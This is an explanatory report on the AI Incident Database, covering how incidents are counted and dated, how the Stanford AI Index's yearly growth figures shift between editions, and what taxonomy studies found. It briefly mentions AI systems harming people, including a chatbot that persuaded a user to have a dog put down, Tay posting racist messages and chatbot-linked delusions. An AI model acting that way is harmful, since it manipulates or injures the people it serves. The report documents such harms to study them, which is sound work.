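# AI Incident Database data in the Stanford AI Index and academic research

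## How does an event become a number in the AI Incident Database?

The Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database (AIID), a public archive of events in which an AI system allegedly caused or nearly caused harm. Stanford University's AI Index, a yearly statistical report, charts the archive's annual totals, and academic researchers sort the same records by type of harm, sector and cause. Both uses depend on what the editors count as one incident and which year they assign it to.

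Sean McGregor, a machine learning researcher, began work on the AI Incident Database in late 2018, according to his later post for the database. His first partner was the Partnership on AI, a body funded by technology companies and governed jointly by companies and civil society groups. The database opened to the public in November 2020. In its founding paper, *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents*, McGregor (2020) argued that companies kept repeating the same mistakes with AI because nobody kept a common record of them. In commercial aviation, the US National Transportation Safety Board keeps a searchable file of accidents and near-accidents. McGregor partly credits such records for an 81-fold fall in air deaths per passenger mile since 1970. He took a second idea from computer security, where the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures list gives every publicly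 known software flaw a number so that everyone can refer to it in the same way.

The AIID relies on documents published by others, mostly news articles, and its editors do not investigate the events themselves, whereas aviation records draw on flight logs and expert investigations. Aviation also has settled definitions of an accident and an incident, while the AIID's editors use a set of rules that has grown as new kinds of cases came in.

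The latest totals, from March 2026, are 1,366 incidents and 5,499 reports. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) takes them from the MIT AI Incident Tracker, a separate project that processes the AI Incident Database's data. In mid-November 2026, the newest record on the database's homepage was number 1828. This is an upper limit on the number of incidents, because editors retire a number when they merge two records of the same event.

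### From a news story to a record

Incident 37 concerns a recruiting tool that Amazon reportedly developed between 2014 and 2017 to score job applicants. The company purportedly trained it on a decade of résumés, mostly from men, and its rankings allegedly showed gender bias. Reuters ran the story in 2018, and the record now has 34 reports, according to the AI Incident Database's *Enterprise AI systems* page. The record is much older than the current rules in version 2 of the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (2026) by Atherton and McGregor, so what follows describes how an editor would handle the same story today.

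First, somebody submits the article through a web form. Anyone can do this, and the AI Incident Database's *About* page encourages people to submit when in doubt. In practice, many submissions come from Daniel Atherton, the lead editor. The page's leaderboard credits him with 902 new incidents, anonymous submitters with 156, and Khoa Lam, a former data editor, with 93. The page lists only Atherton and McGregor as incident editors.

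At this stage the article is only a report, meaning a source document with its own title, author, publication date and text. To turn it into an incident, the editor has to be satisfied on five points:

- There is a specific event, or a traceable series of events.
- The source identifies an AI system, though perhaps not the exact model.
- The system helped to cause what happened.
- There was harm, or a credible near harm.
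- At least one source supports the essentials.

A story about one company's hiring tool and the applicants it scored can qualify, but a general complaint that hiring software is biased does not meet the first criterion.

To judge causation, Atherton and McGregor give editors a "but-for" test, which asks whether this particular harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. AI need not be the only cause or even the main one. In the Amazon case, human recruiters might well have favoured men too, as the skewed résumés suggest, but the harm would not have happened in much the same way without a model that had learned to score applicants from past hiring. Deliberate misuse, such as a scammer's use of a cloned voice, also meets the test, even though the software did exactly what its user wanted. A leak of data that a company had gathered for AI training does not meet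 it if ordinary access controls were at fault.

Harm covers injury, psychological harm, financial loss, damage to reputation, interference with civil liberties, institutional and political harm, and environmental damage. The threshold is low enough that a corrected court filing can qualify, but a chatbot outage that only annoys people does not. The title of the record for Amazon's tool includes the word "experimental", and errors confined to testing are presumed not to qualify, so the editor would need evidence that the rankings affected real applicants.

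An event counts as near harm only if something outside the system prevented the damage, such as a worker cutting the power to a robot that is moving dangerously. If the robot detects its own fault and shuts down, the event usually isn't near harm, because the safeguard is part of the system.

Once the story passes, the editor searches the archive for the same event. If a record exists, the editor adds the article to it as another report. Otherwise, the editor creates a new record with its own number, the incident ID. A second newspaper's version, a later lawsuit or a regulator's inquiry normally adds a report to the existing record, so a record can have 34 reports and still count as one incident.

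The editor then writes a title and a description of about 500 characters, assigns a date, and names the alleged developer, the alleged deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. The titles often use words like "allegedly" and "reportedly" because the database records public allegations, and its editors do not rule on whether each one is true. They may restate a court's finding as a finding, but a settlement without admission leaves the claim an allegation. If later reporting leaves no good reason to think AI was involved, they may reclassify or remove the record. An AIID total therefore counts documented allegations that met the database's editorial criteria.

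### What counts as one

Much of the material about AI risk never enters the incident count. By 2022 the review queue had filled with submissions that described a danger but no event, and *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) proposed a second tier for them. The current rules define an *issue* as an alleged harm or near harm that has not yet occurred or been detected. For example, a paper demonstrating a theoretical attack on a class of models is an issue, while an attack on a real target is an incident.

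McGregor, Paeth and Lam also introduced the *variant* for systems that repeatedly fail in the same way. A variant is a separate event that involves the same system as an incident already on file and has substantially similar causes and harms. Editors can file it under the existing incident, so a product's tenth failure of the same kind does not add a tenth incident. They can also open a new record when filing it there would hide a distinct actor, place or institutional response. I doubt two editors would always make the same choice.

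A single campaign can add more than one incident to the count. A coordinated operation with common actors, tools and aims can be one incident, and an event within it can also have its own record if something such as a separate victim, date or consequence makes it worth finding on its own. The same article may support both records. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to link the two, but not to create a record for every post or image.

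These rules don't weight incidents by size. Discord's automated moderation system reportedly banned more than 8,000 users by mistake, which the database counts as one incident (Incident 1585). When scammers reportedly approached two Florida families with AI-generated pictures of their missing dogs, the database recorded a separate incident for each family (Incidents 1477 and 1478).

### Which year

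Every incident gets one principal date, the incident date, which belongs to the event and not to the news coverage or the database entry. Editors take the first of these that they can establish:

1. the day the harmful event happened;
2. for an ongoing episode, the day harm first occurred;
3. for a bounded series, the earliest identifiable event;
4. the date of a lawsuit, complaint, recall or investigation;
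5. the first public report of harm;
6. the publication date of the source on which the editor founded the record.

Some incidents are easy to date. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell reportedly filed an emergency bankruptcy motion containing AI-generated errors on April 9, 2026, and Incident 1558 has that date. Amazon's tool is harder to date because the incident reportedly lasted from 2014 to 2017, but the record gives a single day, August 10, 2016. The last three options on the list generally give a date after the event, so a poorly documented incident tends to be counted in too late a year.

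### Three yearly series from the same records

Someone charting "AI incidents per year" can count incidents by incident date, incidents by the date editors added them, or reports by publication date. The Amazon case adds one incident to 2016 in the first chart. In the second, it adds one to 2018 or a later year, because work on the database began in 2018. In the third, it adds 34 reports, spread over the years the articles were published.

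The gap is large for recent records too. *AI Incident Roundup* (Atherton, 2026) lists 148 incident IDs added to the database between May and July 2026. Of the first 122 on the list, 72 have an incident date in 2026, 37 in 2025 and 10 between 2020 and 2024, while three have no date. A chart by date added would put all 122 in 2026, compared with 59% in a chart by incident date.

The number of incidents added in each period mostly reflects editorial work. Editors added 101 incident IDs from August to October 2025, 108 from November to January, and 148 from May to July 2026. The last group included a batch from Kosovo that Atherton had searched for. He warns readers not to treat such clusters as measures of how often harm occurs.

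Reports and incidents also grow at different rates, so readers need to know which of the two a growth rate describes. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) analysed 962 incidents with 4,743 reports. By March 2026, the total number of incidents was 42% higher, but the number of reports was only 16% higher. The exact percentages deserve some caution because the two pairs of figures come from different extractions, which may not have counted reports identically.

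### A total that keeps moving

The database continues to add incidents from past years. Incident 1476, for example, is the arrest of Kimberlee Williams, whom Maryland police allegedly detained wrongly after a facial recognition lead. It is dated June 2021 but entered the database in the spring or summer of 2026, so any total for 2021 published before then omits it. Our World in Data (2025), which republishes the AI Index's series, cautions that the counts for past years continue to change and may differ from the live database.

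Totals can also fall when editors merge duplicates or withdraw a record. Counts for a particular company or type of system are even less stable because editors also revise the labels. For example, merging two names for one firm raises the count under the remaining name without any new event. Atherton and McGregor therefore advise researchers to record the date of the export they used, to read the attached reports and not just the titles, and to cite both. They also warn against treating incident counts as comparative safety rates without a defensible measure of exposure, meaning the amount of AI use in which harm could have occurred.

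### Two other collections

AIAAIC is one of two other sources that often appear beside the AIID. It grew out of a list that Charlie Pownall kept and is now a public repository of incidents and controversies involving AI, algorithms and automation. People submit cases, which go through lengthy vetting before they are fully added to the repository, according to a dataset note on Baselight, a data catalogue. AIAAIC includes controversies and ethical issues, so an entry doesn't have to describe the kind of harmful event that the AIID requires.

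The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor (OECD AIM), which collects automatically from news in several languages and uses AI to label what it finds. Like the AIID, it can group several articles under one event. But it also counts hazards, which are events that could plausibly lead to harm but have not yet done so. The AIID would file many of these as issues or leave them out. In September 2026 the OECD put its total at about 17,629 incidents and hazards, nearly ten times the AIID's highest incident number in November.

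## What has the Stanford AI Index reported about yearly incident growth?

Every edition of the AI Index from 2023 to 2026 reported that AI incidents were rising. The most recent figure is 362 incidents in 2025, up 55% from 233 in 2024. The previous edition reported growth of 56.4% for 2024. These two percentages probably come from different kinds of comparison, and using the same kind for both years shows that growth slowed.

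### Four editions and two databases

Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI) publishes the AI Index each spring. In the 2023 edition, *Technical AI Ethics* (Ngo, 2023) used data from AIAAIC, a repository of AI incidents and controversies, rather than the AIID. AIAAIC had 260 new cases for 2021, 26 times as many as for 2012. The chart stopped at 2021 because AIAAIC takes a long time to vet cases. Ngo warned that older incidents may be underreported, since tracking had improved as awareness grew.

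The 2024 edition switched to the AIID. Its *Responsible AI* chapter (Reuel, 2024) reported 123 incidents in 2023, 32.3% more than in 2022, and repeated the warning about earlier years. The same chapter in the 2025 edition (Reuel, 2025) reported 233 for 2024. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026) gave the figure of 362.

| Edition | Latest count | Stated growth | Stated caveats |
|---|---|---|---|
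| Ngo, 2023 | 260 in 2021 (AIAAIC) | 26 times the 2012 figure | 2022 left out; older incidents may be underreported |
| Reuel, 2024 | 123 in 2023 (AIID) | Up 32.3% on 2022; over twentyfold since 2013 | Earlier incidents may be underreported |
| Reuel, 2025 | 233 in 2024 (AIID) | Up 56.4% on 2023 | Many incidents go unreported; no agreed definition, especially of "serious" ones; past totals change |
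| Stanford HAI, 2026 | 362 in 2025 (AIID) | Up from 233 in 2024 | Slow additions; skew towards English-language media and prominent cases; some regions may be underrepresented; past totals change |

The large multiples in the first two rows come from very small starting counts. Ngo's figure implies about 10 cases in 2012, and Reuel's implies at most six in 2013. If AIAAIC found five more cases for 2012, its multiple would drop from 26 to about 17. Both editions warn that data for the early years are sparse, so these multiples deserve less weight than the year-on-year changes.

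The 2026 edition also includes two incident measures from outside the AIID. The OECD's automated news monitor, OECD AIM, counted 435 incidents in January 2026 and averaged 326 a month over six months. A survey of business leaders, run with the consultancy McKinsey, had no respondents from China. It found that the share of organisations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025. Among those organisations, the share with three to five incidents rose from 30% to 50%, while the share with one or two fell from 42% to 29%.

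### Why the two series do not join

Reuel gave no reason for the switch from AIAAIC to the AIID in 2024, and that edition's incident section mentions AIAAIC only in a footnote, as another database of AI incidents. Timeliness may have been a motive, though this is a guess. Because of AIAAIC's vetting, the 2023 edition had no data for 2022, whereas the AIID let the 2024 edition report on 2023.

A chart that joined the two series would show incidents falling by 64% from 2021 to 2022, although both editions reported a rise. AIAAIC has 260 cases for 2021, and the AIID has about 93 incidents for 2022 (123 divided by 1.323).

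The two databases count different things. Ngo's examples from AIAAIC include the creation of Midjourney, an image generator that critics attacked over copyright, privacy and artists' jobs. Another is a system Intel was developing with a start-up to read students' emotions on Zoom. Under the AIID's current rules, an editor would probably file the Intel project as an issue, because the complaint concerned what the system might do to students. The dates also differ. Ngo dated the examples by when people reported them to AIAAIC and noted that some of the events had begun in earlier years.

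Since both charts cover 2012 to 2021, a researcher could calculate the ratio between them in those years and use it to rescale one to match the other. This would work only if the ratio stayed roughly constant, and no edition of the AI Index contains evidence that it did.

By 2026 the main alternative to the AIID was OECD AIM, and the AI Index explained in a footnote that it still relied on the AIID for its "reliability and stable incident records". According to the chapter, the AIID's human editors produce better records than an automated system does, but additions are slower and coverage is narrower. "Stable" is an odd word, because the totals for past years keep changing, according to the next footnote. It may mean that a single record stays in place once it has a number, but the AI Index charts the yearly totals.

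### How 123 became 149

Reuel's 2025 text doesn't state the revised total for 2023, but it can be calculated from the growth rate. If 233 is 56.4% more than the 2023 count, that count must be 233 / 1.564, or about 149. The previous edition reported 123. The 2023 count therefore rose by about 26 incidents, or 21%, between the two editions, even though the year was already over when the earlier one came out.

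There are therefore two ways to compute the growth from 2023 to 2024:

- Taking both years from the 2025 edition gives 149 to 233, a rise of 56%.
- Taking each year's first published figure gives 123 to 233, a rise of 89%.

When the AI Index extracted the data, editors had had an extra year to find incidents from 2023, so the 2023 count was more complete than the 2024 count. The first calculation doesn't account for this difference. If late records for 2024 kept arriving, as they had for 2023, then 56% is too low.

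The second calculation compares the two years' counts at about the same point, a few months after each year ended. It assumes that the AIID's editors worked equally fast and searched equally widely in both periods. If they had become quicker or received more submissions, the count for 2024 would be higher even if the number of actual incidents had not changed.

Comparing the first-published counts gives the same 89% growth as assuming that the 2024 count will be revised upwards by 21%, as the 2023 count was, and that the 2023 count will not rise further. Raising 233 by 21% gives 282, which is 89% more than 149.

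A later count allows a partial check of that forecast. *When AI goes wrong* (2025), an article in the United Arab Emirates newspaper The National, used AIID data and reported 265 incidents for 2024 as of July 2, 2025. That is 14% more than the 233 the AI Index had published about three months earlier, and 78% more than the 149 for 2023. The 78% figure is probably a little too high because 2023 may also have gained records by then. The AIID's records most likely grew by between 56% and 89% from 2023 to 2024.

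For a headline figure, the comparison within one vintage is the fairer of the two. It counts both years from the same state of the archive, including any merged duplicates and changed rules, and the likely direction of its error is known. The AI Index rightly used this comparison in 2025, but should have added that its figure was probably an underestimate.

### Did the 2026 edition update the 233?

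The 2026 edition of the AI Index probably reused the 2025 edition's total for 2024 instead of recounting. Both editions give 233 incidents, but The National had found 265 nine months before the 2026 edition. Totals can fall when editors merge duplicates, but the AIID's count is unlikely to have dropped by 32 to exactly the old figure by chance. The National may also have counted by a different date, since its article doesn't specify one. Comparing the data file that the AI Index publishes for its chart with an AIID export from early 2026 would show whether the total was reused.

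If the 233 is old, the rise from 233 to 362 is based on first-published figures. Using figures from the same version of the data, the rise would be from 265 or more to 362, or 37% at most. The table shows both methods for both years.

| Method | 2023 to 2024 | 2024 to 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First-published figures | 89% | 55% |
| One vintage | 56% | About 37% or less |

The 2025 edition printed the 56%, and the 2026 edition's figures imply the 55%. The growth rate looks steady across the two editions, but it falls within each row of the table. In absolute terms, growth did not slow. On first-published figures, the AIID's yearly incident count rose by 110 from 2023 to 2024 and by 129 from 2024 to 2025.

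The 2025 total of 362 is also provisional. According to TechRound, the news site Cybernews counted 346 incidents in the AIID's entries for 2025. Cybernews probably used an earlier snapshot of the database. If the 2025 total grows by 21% in the year after publication, as the 2023 total did, it will reach about 440.

Readers can't easily reproduce any of these counts. The credit line under each chart names the AIID and a year, but not the day the AI Index extracted the data. In the 2025 and 2026 editions, the chapter appendix lists the keywords that staff used to find conference papers on responsible AI. It doesn't describe how they counted incidents or which date they used to assign an incident to a year.

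### From "ethical misuse" to harm

The AI Index kept the phrase "ethical misuse" when it changed its data source from AIAAIC to the AIID. In 2023, Ngo described AIAAIC as tracking incidents related to the "ethical misuse" of AI. Reuel wrote in 2024 that the AIID "tracks instances of ethical misuse of AI", and the 2025 edition has the same sentence. The sentence gives two examples, self-driving cars that kill pedestrians and facial recognition that leads to wrongful arrests. The first is hard to call misuse, since a car can hit someone while its owner is using it as intended.

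The 2026 edition describes the AIID as a repository of documented cases in which AI systems "have caused or nearly caused harm". This description is much closer to what the editors collect, and it covers accidents as well as deliberate abuse. It still omits the word "alleged", although the AIID records allegations. The National, which worked directly from the database, kept the word in its definition.

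The word "report" is another source of confusion. A highlight in the 2025 edition reads "the number of AI incident reports continues to increase", but the figure it cites, 233, is the number of incidents, not source documents.

The Index's caveats improved more than its definitions. In 2023 and 2024, the main warning was that old incidents might be missing, so the rise might look steeper than it was. In 2025, Reuel added that the current total was also too low, and suggested that greater familiarity with AI might be leading people to report more incidents. The 2026 edition named the kinds of places and events that the AIID tends to miss.

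The AI Index first included a note about changing totals in 2025. According to the note, the chart may not match the figures on the AIID's website. The note omits that the chart may also differ from the previous edition of the AI Index, and neither edition gives the size of the revisions. A reader who saw "123 incidents" in the 2024 edition and "a 56.4% increase" in the 2025 edition would have had to calculate the earlier year's total from the percentage to notice that it had changed.

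### What happens to the number afterwards

Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026* (2026) gives most of these caveats only in the section on incidents and its footnotes. The highlights at the front of the chapter give the figures of 362 and 233 and name the database, but mention no limitations. The sixth of the report's top takeaways repeats both figures under a heading about "incidents rising sharply" without naming the AIID. Its only indication of how the figures were produced is the word "documented".

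The chart on the research site Our World in Data has better caveats, but its title is worse. The 2025 version kept the warnings about undercounting, changing totals and the lack of an agreed definition of serious incidents. However, its title still referred to "incidents and controversies" a year after the AI Index had stopped using AIAAIC. The subtitle gave two examples that Ngo had taken from AIAAIC for the 2023 edition, a deepfake of Ukraine's president surrendering and AI monitoring of calls from US prisons. Judging by a copy of an older dataset on Baselight, Our World in Data once carried the AIAAIC series for 2012 to 2021 and apparently kept the old labels when it switched to the new numbers.

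Our World in Data's *Annual reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2026), updated in April 2026, extends the series to 2025 and adopts the new description of harm and near harm, though its title still includes "controversies". It warns that undercounting is likely to be worse in regions with less media coverage and that past figures may change.

News reports vary more. Wanyoike (2025), in *Number of reported AI incidents, 2012-2024*, an infographic for the Kenyan newspaper The Star, said that cases had "surged to 233" and took the rise as a sign of growing challenges in deploying AI safely. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, an article for a cybersecurity audience, repeated the 2026 figures and named both the AIID and the OECD's monitor, but left out the skew towards English-language media and the warning about changing totals.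 It also linked the increase to the wider use of AI without mentioning that people may have become more willing to report incidents.

The most careful of these articles, Booth's *What the Numbers Show About AI's Harms* (2026) in TIME, used the AIID directly instead of the AI Index and interviewed Atherton, one of the database's editors. Atherton said that the rise partly reflects closer media scrutiny, that journalists cover only some of the incidents, and that not all of this coverage reaches the database. Booth reported that incidents in the first ten months of 2025 had passed the total for 2024, but didn't mention that the 2024 total could still change.

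## What have researchers found by classifying the incidents?

Researchers classify incidents by selecting a set of records, labeling each one using a taxonomy (a fixed set of categories, such as types of harm or causes of failure), and counting the labels or checking which ones occur together. They have found that deepfakes and other deliberate abuse account for many recent records, and that generative AI often harms people who never used it. They disagree about how much harm comes from faulty systems, partly because they label the same kind of event differently.

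### One incident under two taxonomies

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University designed one of the earliest taxonomies for the AIID, and it focuses mainly on harm. In *Adding Structure to AI Harm*, Hoffmann and Frase (2023) distinguish tangible harm, such as a broken arm or lost income, from intangible harm, such as psychological harm. An outsider can verify tangible harm but usually cannot observe intangible harm directly. They also separate harm that happened from harm that could have happened.

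The Goals, Methods and Failures (GMF) taxonomy covers the technical causes of incidents. Outsiders rarely know exactly why a system failed, so Pittaras and McGregor, in *A Taxonomic System for Failure Cause Analysis of Open Source AI Incidents*, have experts infer the likely causes from public reports. The experts record what the system was for, what technique it used and what probably went wrong, and mark whether each answer is known or only potential.

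Hoffmann and Frase use the example of the Dutch tax authority's fraud-detection model, which wrongly flagged thousands of families for cheating on childcare benefits. In CSET's terms, the resulting debts are a tangible harm (financial loss), and the disproportionate flagging of immigrant families is an intangible harm. A GMF annotator might record "fraud detection" as the goal, "risk scoring" as the method and "biased training data" as a potential failure, though these GMF labels are illustrative and not the ones on file. CSET's labels would help someone studying the harm to the families, while the GMF labels would help an engineer building a similar model.

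The Dutch case is also hard to file. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*, point out that nobody knows exactly when the faulty components entered the decisions, or when the harm to the families ended. An editor could record one incident or thousands. They describe three other kinds of difficult case:

- A widely used system repeats the same failure, and the reports lack the details needed to tell one event from another.
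- The harm shows up only across society, as when YouTube allegedly recommended election-fraud content most heavily to people who already doubted the result.
- The facts are unavailable to outsiders, or nobody kept the records.

By 2024, annotators had coded 214 of the database's more than 750 incidents under the CSET taxonomy and 188 under GMF. For CSET, two people code each incident independently before a peer review, according to the AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-3* page. Paeth and colleagues found that better definitions and examples reduced disagreement between annotators but did not remove it. GMF is also hard to apply to deepfakes, because software that produces a convincing fake has not failed technically.

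### Five studies and their samples

Later researchers mostly wrote their own taxonomies. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) sorted incidents by how the harm came about, and *From Incidents to Insights* examined who was harmed and who responded. *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2025) covered only systems that produce text, images, audio or video. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) compared incidents with the risks that companies disclose to investors. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied incidents involving children.

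| Study | Incidents | Source | Coders | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann | 200, chosen at random | AIID | The author | No figure given |
| *From Incidents to Insights* | 962 | AIID | Two authors (harmed groups) | Cross-checked; no figure given |
| Li and colleagues | 499 | AIID and AIAAIC | Two authors | Resolved by discussion; no figure given |
| Allmendinger and colleagues | 1,901, from a pool of 9,001 | AIID, AIAAIC and OECD AIM | Two language models | 0.92 between the main model and a human, on 100 incidents |
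| Jiao and colleagues | 1,331 | OECD AIM (1,143), AIAAIC (141) and AIID (47) | Two researchers | 0.73 for harms, 0.67 for failures |

In the agreement figures, 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means the level expected by chance. Only the studies in the first two rows describe the AIID by itself. The study of child-related incidents took under 4% of them from the AIID, so it is mostly evidence about what the OECD's automated monitor collects.

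### How the harm comes about

Hoffmann derived six mechanisms from more than 200 incidents that CSET had already coded. Those were not a random selection, so Hoffmann then tested the mechanisms on a random sample of 200. The six are:

- **Harm by design:** the developer built the system to do harm, like an app that makes fake nude images.
- **Misuse:** a user turns an ordinary system to harmful ends, like the forum users who made cloned celebrity voices say hateful things.
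- **Attack:** someone exploits a weakness in the system. Most of these records describe experiments.
- **AI failure:** the system makes an error, malfunctions or gives biased results. An Arkansas algorithm miscalculated home care for more than 19% of the disabled people in one programme, which came to light only in court.
- **Failure of human oversight:** the person in charge does not correct the system. Software in the UK flagged 97% of recordings from an English test as suspicious, and reviewers still ruled more than half of those tests invalid.
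- **Integration harm:** the system works as intended but does damage in its setting. A gunshot detector in Chicago sent police out so often that they answered emergency calls more slowly.

AI failure was the most common mechanism, accounting for 89 of the 200 incidents (44.5%). The margin of error for a random sample of this size is about seven percentage points, so the share in the whole AIID was probably between 38% and 51%. In another 48 incidents, Hoffmann could not tell whether someone had misused a general tool or built one to do harm, because the reports did not identify the underlying model.

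Hoffmann also concluded that most incidents were unintentional. This result partly reflects Hoffmann's rule of coding borderline cases as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise.

One well-documented case like Chicago's is enough to show that a working system can cause integration harm, but the ranking of mechanisms depends on how often each one appears. The cases also show that simple, single-purpose systems can hurt people. They are not enough to establish Hoffmann's claim that the risk of harm correlates only weakly with a model's capabilities, because the study has no measure of each system's capability or of how much people used it.

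Li and colleagues found malicious use in 198 of 499 generative AI incidents (40%) and hallucination, where a system presents false information as fact, in 56 (11%). Among incidents involving children, Jiao and colleagues attributed 779 (59%) to how organisations deployed and governed a system, 297 to misuse, 196 to technical failure and 59 to the handling of private data.

These rankings conflict less than they appear to, because the studies sample different technologies and victims, define their labels differently, and follow different counting rules. Hoffmann classifies nude-image apps as harm by design, while Li and colleagues classify non-consensual sexual images as malicious use. Jiao and colleagues also chose malicious use for a case in Almendralejo, Spain, where classmates used a nude-image app on schoolgirls' photographs. Li and colleagues could give an incident several failure labels,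 so a lawyer's filing of invented citations counted as both hallucination and improper use. Jiao and colleagues allowed only one label per incident.

Jiao and colleagues call their findings on failures provisional because their coders agreed only moderately. One of the hardest choices was between a violation of social norms (398 incidents) and a breach of rules or governance (227). Both labels belong to the deployment group, so confusing them would not change the group's total of 779, which makes that total more reliable than the counts for its individual labels.

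### Who gets hurt

Most of the incidents that Li and colleagues coded harmed people or groups who had not used the system. The largest category was harm to autonomy (178 incidents), which includes impersonation and the loss of rights over one's work or likeness. In all but one of those incidents, the victim was not the user. An earlier study of 639 incidents by Velázquez and colleagues (2024) found that AI of all kinds mostly harmed the person using it. Li and colleagues take the contrast as evidence that generative AI does harm in a different way.

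That is probably only part of the explanation. *From Incidents to Insights* also covers all kinds of AI, and it found harm to users in just 35% of incidents. It found harm to members of the public going about ordinary civic life in 39%, and to vulnerable people in 34%, with some incidents in more than one group. Some of the gap between the studies may come from the coding, because Velázquez and colleagues used language models to classify their incidents, while *From Incidents to Insights* labelled victims by hand with different categories.

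When an incident involved more than two types of harm, Li and colleagues' coders kept only the two most severe. They judged severity partly by the size of the group affected, so harm to a single user could be left out. When the outcome was unclear, they coded the worst plausible version. For example, in one incident a chatbot persuaded a user to have a dog put down, and the coders assumed that the decision was wrong.

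Still, even one scam victim who has never used a voice-cloning app shows that safeguards aimed at users can miss the people at risk. Only the word "most" depends on the sample, which Li and colleagues say is probably not representative.

For children, the largest category of individual harm was damage to dignity and identity (475 incidents), and 316 of those incidents involved sexualisation. Psychological harm was second, with 409 incidents. Jiao and colleagues warn against treating these counts as a ranking of dangers, because emotional dependence on a chatbot develops in private and seldom produces an event to report.

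### Sectors

Fewer figures are available by sector. Among the first 100 incidents that CSET coded, the AI Incident Database lists harm to transportation in 10, healthcare in four, communications and government facilities in two each, and information technology in one. The sector field covers only what the US government designates as critical infrastructure, so these counts are not a breakdown of all 100 incidents. People died in eight of the 100.

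Driving is also prominent in the larger sample used in *From Incidents to Insights*, which includes 41 Tesla crashes. In 37% of the incidents where one known organisation built the system and another deployed it, the deployer was a government body. About a third of those incidents concerned police. Seven involved ShotSpotter, the gunshot detector used in Chicago. The authors caution that there may be so many police cases because a small team of editors submitted many of them.

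Hoffmann counted at least eleven incidents of wrongful arrest after faulty facial recognition. In the generative AI sample, almost all the incidents that combined hallucination with harm to civil rights involved someone presenting false information from an AI system in court. These findings are good evidence that both problems recur, but they don't give an error rate for police forces or lawyers.

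### Missing names and missing answers

*From Incidents to Insights* found that the alleged developer and deployer were the same organisation in almost 45% of incidents. Large technology companies appeared in 35% of all incidents. Neither the developer nor the deployer was known in 9.4%, and four-fifths of those incidents involved deepfakes.

The gap is wider in recent records. Booth reported that the developer is unknown in more than a third of incidents since 2023. Atherton told him that when a scam circulates on Facebook or Instagram, the coverage implicates Meta but rarely identifies the tool used to make the fake. Ranking companies by number of incidents will therefore tend to overstate the role of platforms relative to the makers of such tools.

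Tagging choices can also change these rankings. In one incident, the AIID lists the hackers who exploited Meta's AI system as deployers alongside Meta. Allmendinger and colleagues ignored the databases' labels and had a language model identify the companies from the articles, but agreement between their two models was lower for deployers (0.66 to 0.84 across three runs) than for the type of risk (0.88 to 0.90).

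In 2023, AIID editors began tagging reports as official responses to incidents. *From Incidents to Insights* examined 163 tagged reports, attached to 48 incidents, and found that only five (3%) met the AIID's definition, which requires a public statement from the developer or deployer. One was Microsoft's blog post about Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within a day of its release. The other tagged reports contained quotes that journalists had obtained from companies, or reactions from parents, lawmakers and other outsiders. An incident involving fake nude images at a New Jersey high school had 21 tagged reports.

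This weakens one of the paper's main comparisons. Incidents with the same developer and deployer make up 45% of the database but 33% of those with responses. The paper interprets this as a sign that having an identifiable culprit does not bring accountability. But only 48 incidents have responses, so the 33% is 16 incidents, compared with about 22 if the shares had matched, and most of the tags record public reaction. The close reading of the five official statements is more persuasive, because it found that none explained what the company had learned or would do differently.

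### Incidents set against company filings

US-listed companies must tell investors about risks that could matter to them financially. Allmendinger and colleagues checked whether companies had disclosed the type of risk each incident involved, either before the incident or in their next regular filing. They found no such disclosure for half of the 1,901 incidents. Filings covered 67% of system failures, such as false output and security flaws, but only 2% of social harms, such as disinformation and the concentration of power.

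The 50% figure depends heavily on which incidents and companies are included, since five companies account for 76% of the sample. The contrast between failures and social harms is more robust. When the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents within a year, 29% of the social harms had prior disclosure by chance, compared with the 1% observed. The gap also persisted within the 13 companies that had both kinds of incident.

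The standard for a match is lenient toward the company, because a general warning about the type of risk counts as disclosure. Both models used for coding are from Anthropic's Claude family and may make the same mistakes, so comparing their coding with a human's gives better evidence of accuracy than comparing the two models with each other.

### The MIT AI Incident Tracker

Hand-coding has not kept up with the database. The MIT AI Incident Tracker uses a language model to classify every AIID incident. *Scalable AI Incident Classification* (Mylius, 2025) describes two steps. The model first summarises the reports, lists the harms and assigns a type of risk, a cause and a level under the EU's AI Act. In a separate request, the model then rates the severity of each harm in ten categories, using only the list of harms, because the commentary in news articles had led to errors. Mylius's spot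 checks suggested that about 20% of incidents had a severity rating one or two points away from a human's, and he advised treating the trends as illustrative.

Trends differ sharply by type of risk. According to Booth, incidents involving malicious actors had grown eightfold since 2022, more than any other type. The AI Index's totals grew about fourfold from 2022 to 2025, so the malicious share roughly doubled. Incidents from people's interaction with AI, including delusions linked to chatbots, also rose. Incidents of misinformation and discrimination fell in 2025, but Booth's overall count for that year ended in October. If the tracker's data ended then too, missing months and late entries may explain part of the fall.

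Self-driving cars, facial recognition and content moderation were among the most common systems in incidents before 2023, but incidents involving deepfake video have since outnumbered those involving all three combined. An earlier version of the MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker* classified 329 of 426 malicious-actor incidents as fraud, scams and targeted manipulation. The repository also reported that toxic and malicious content had become more harmful over seven years, and that only one incident had caused more than negligible direct environmental damage.

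These claims are all about frequency or degree, so they depend on the model labelling incidents consistently. The MIT AI Risk Repository's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a first test in which two human reviewers and eight language models classified the same 10 incidents. The reviewers' agreement with each other was only 0.31 on severity and 0.56 on the AI Act level. Four of the models did worse than chance on the AI Act level when compared with the labels the reviewers settled on after discussion. The team then rewrote the instructions, and one model, Claude Opus 4.6, matched or beat the agreement between the reviewers on all five taxonomies.

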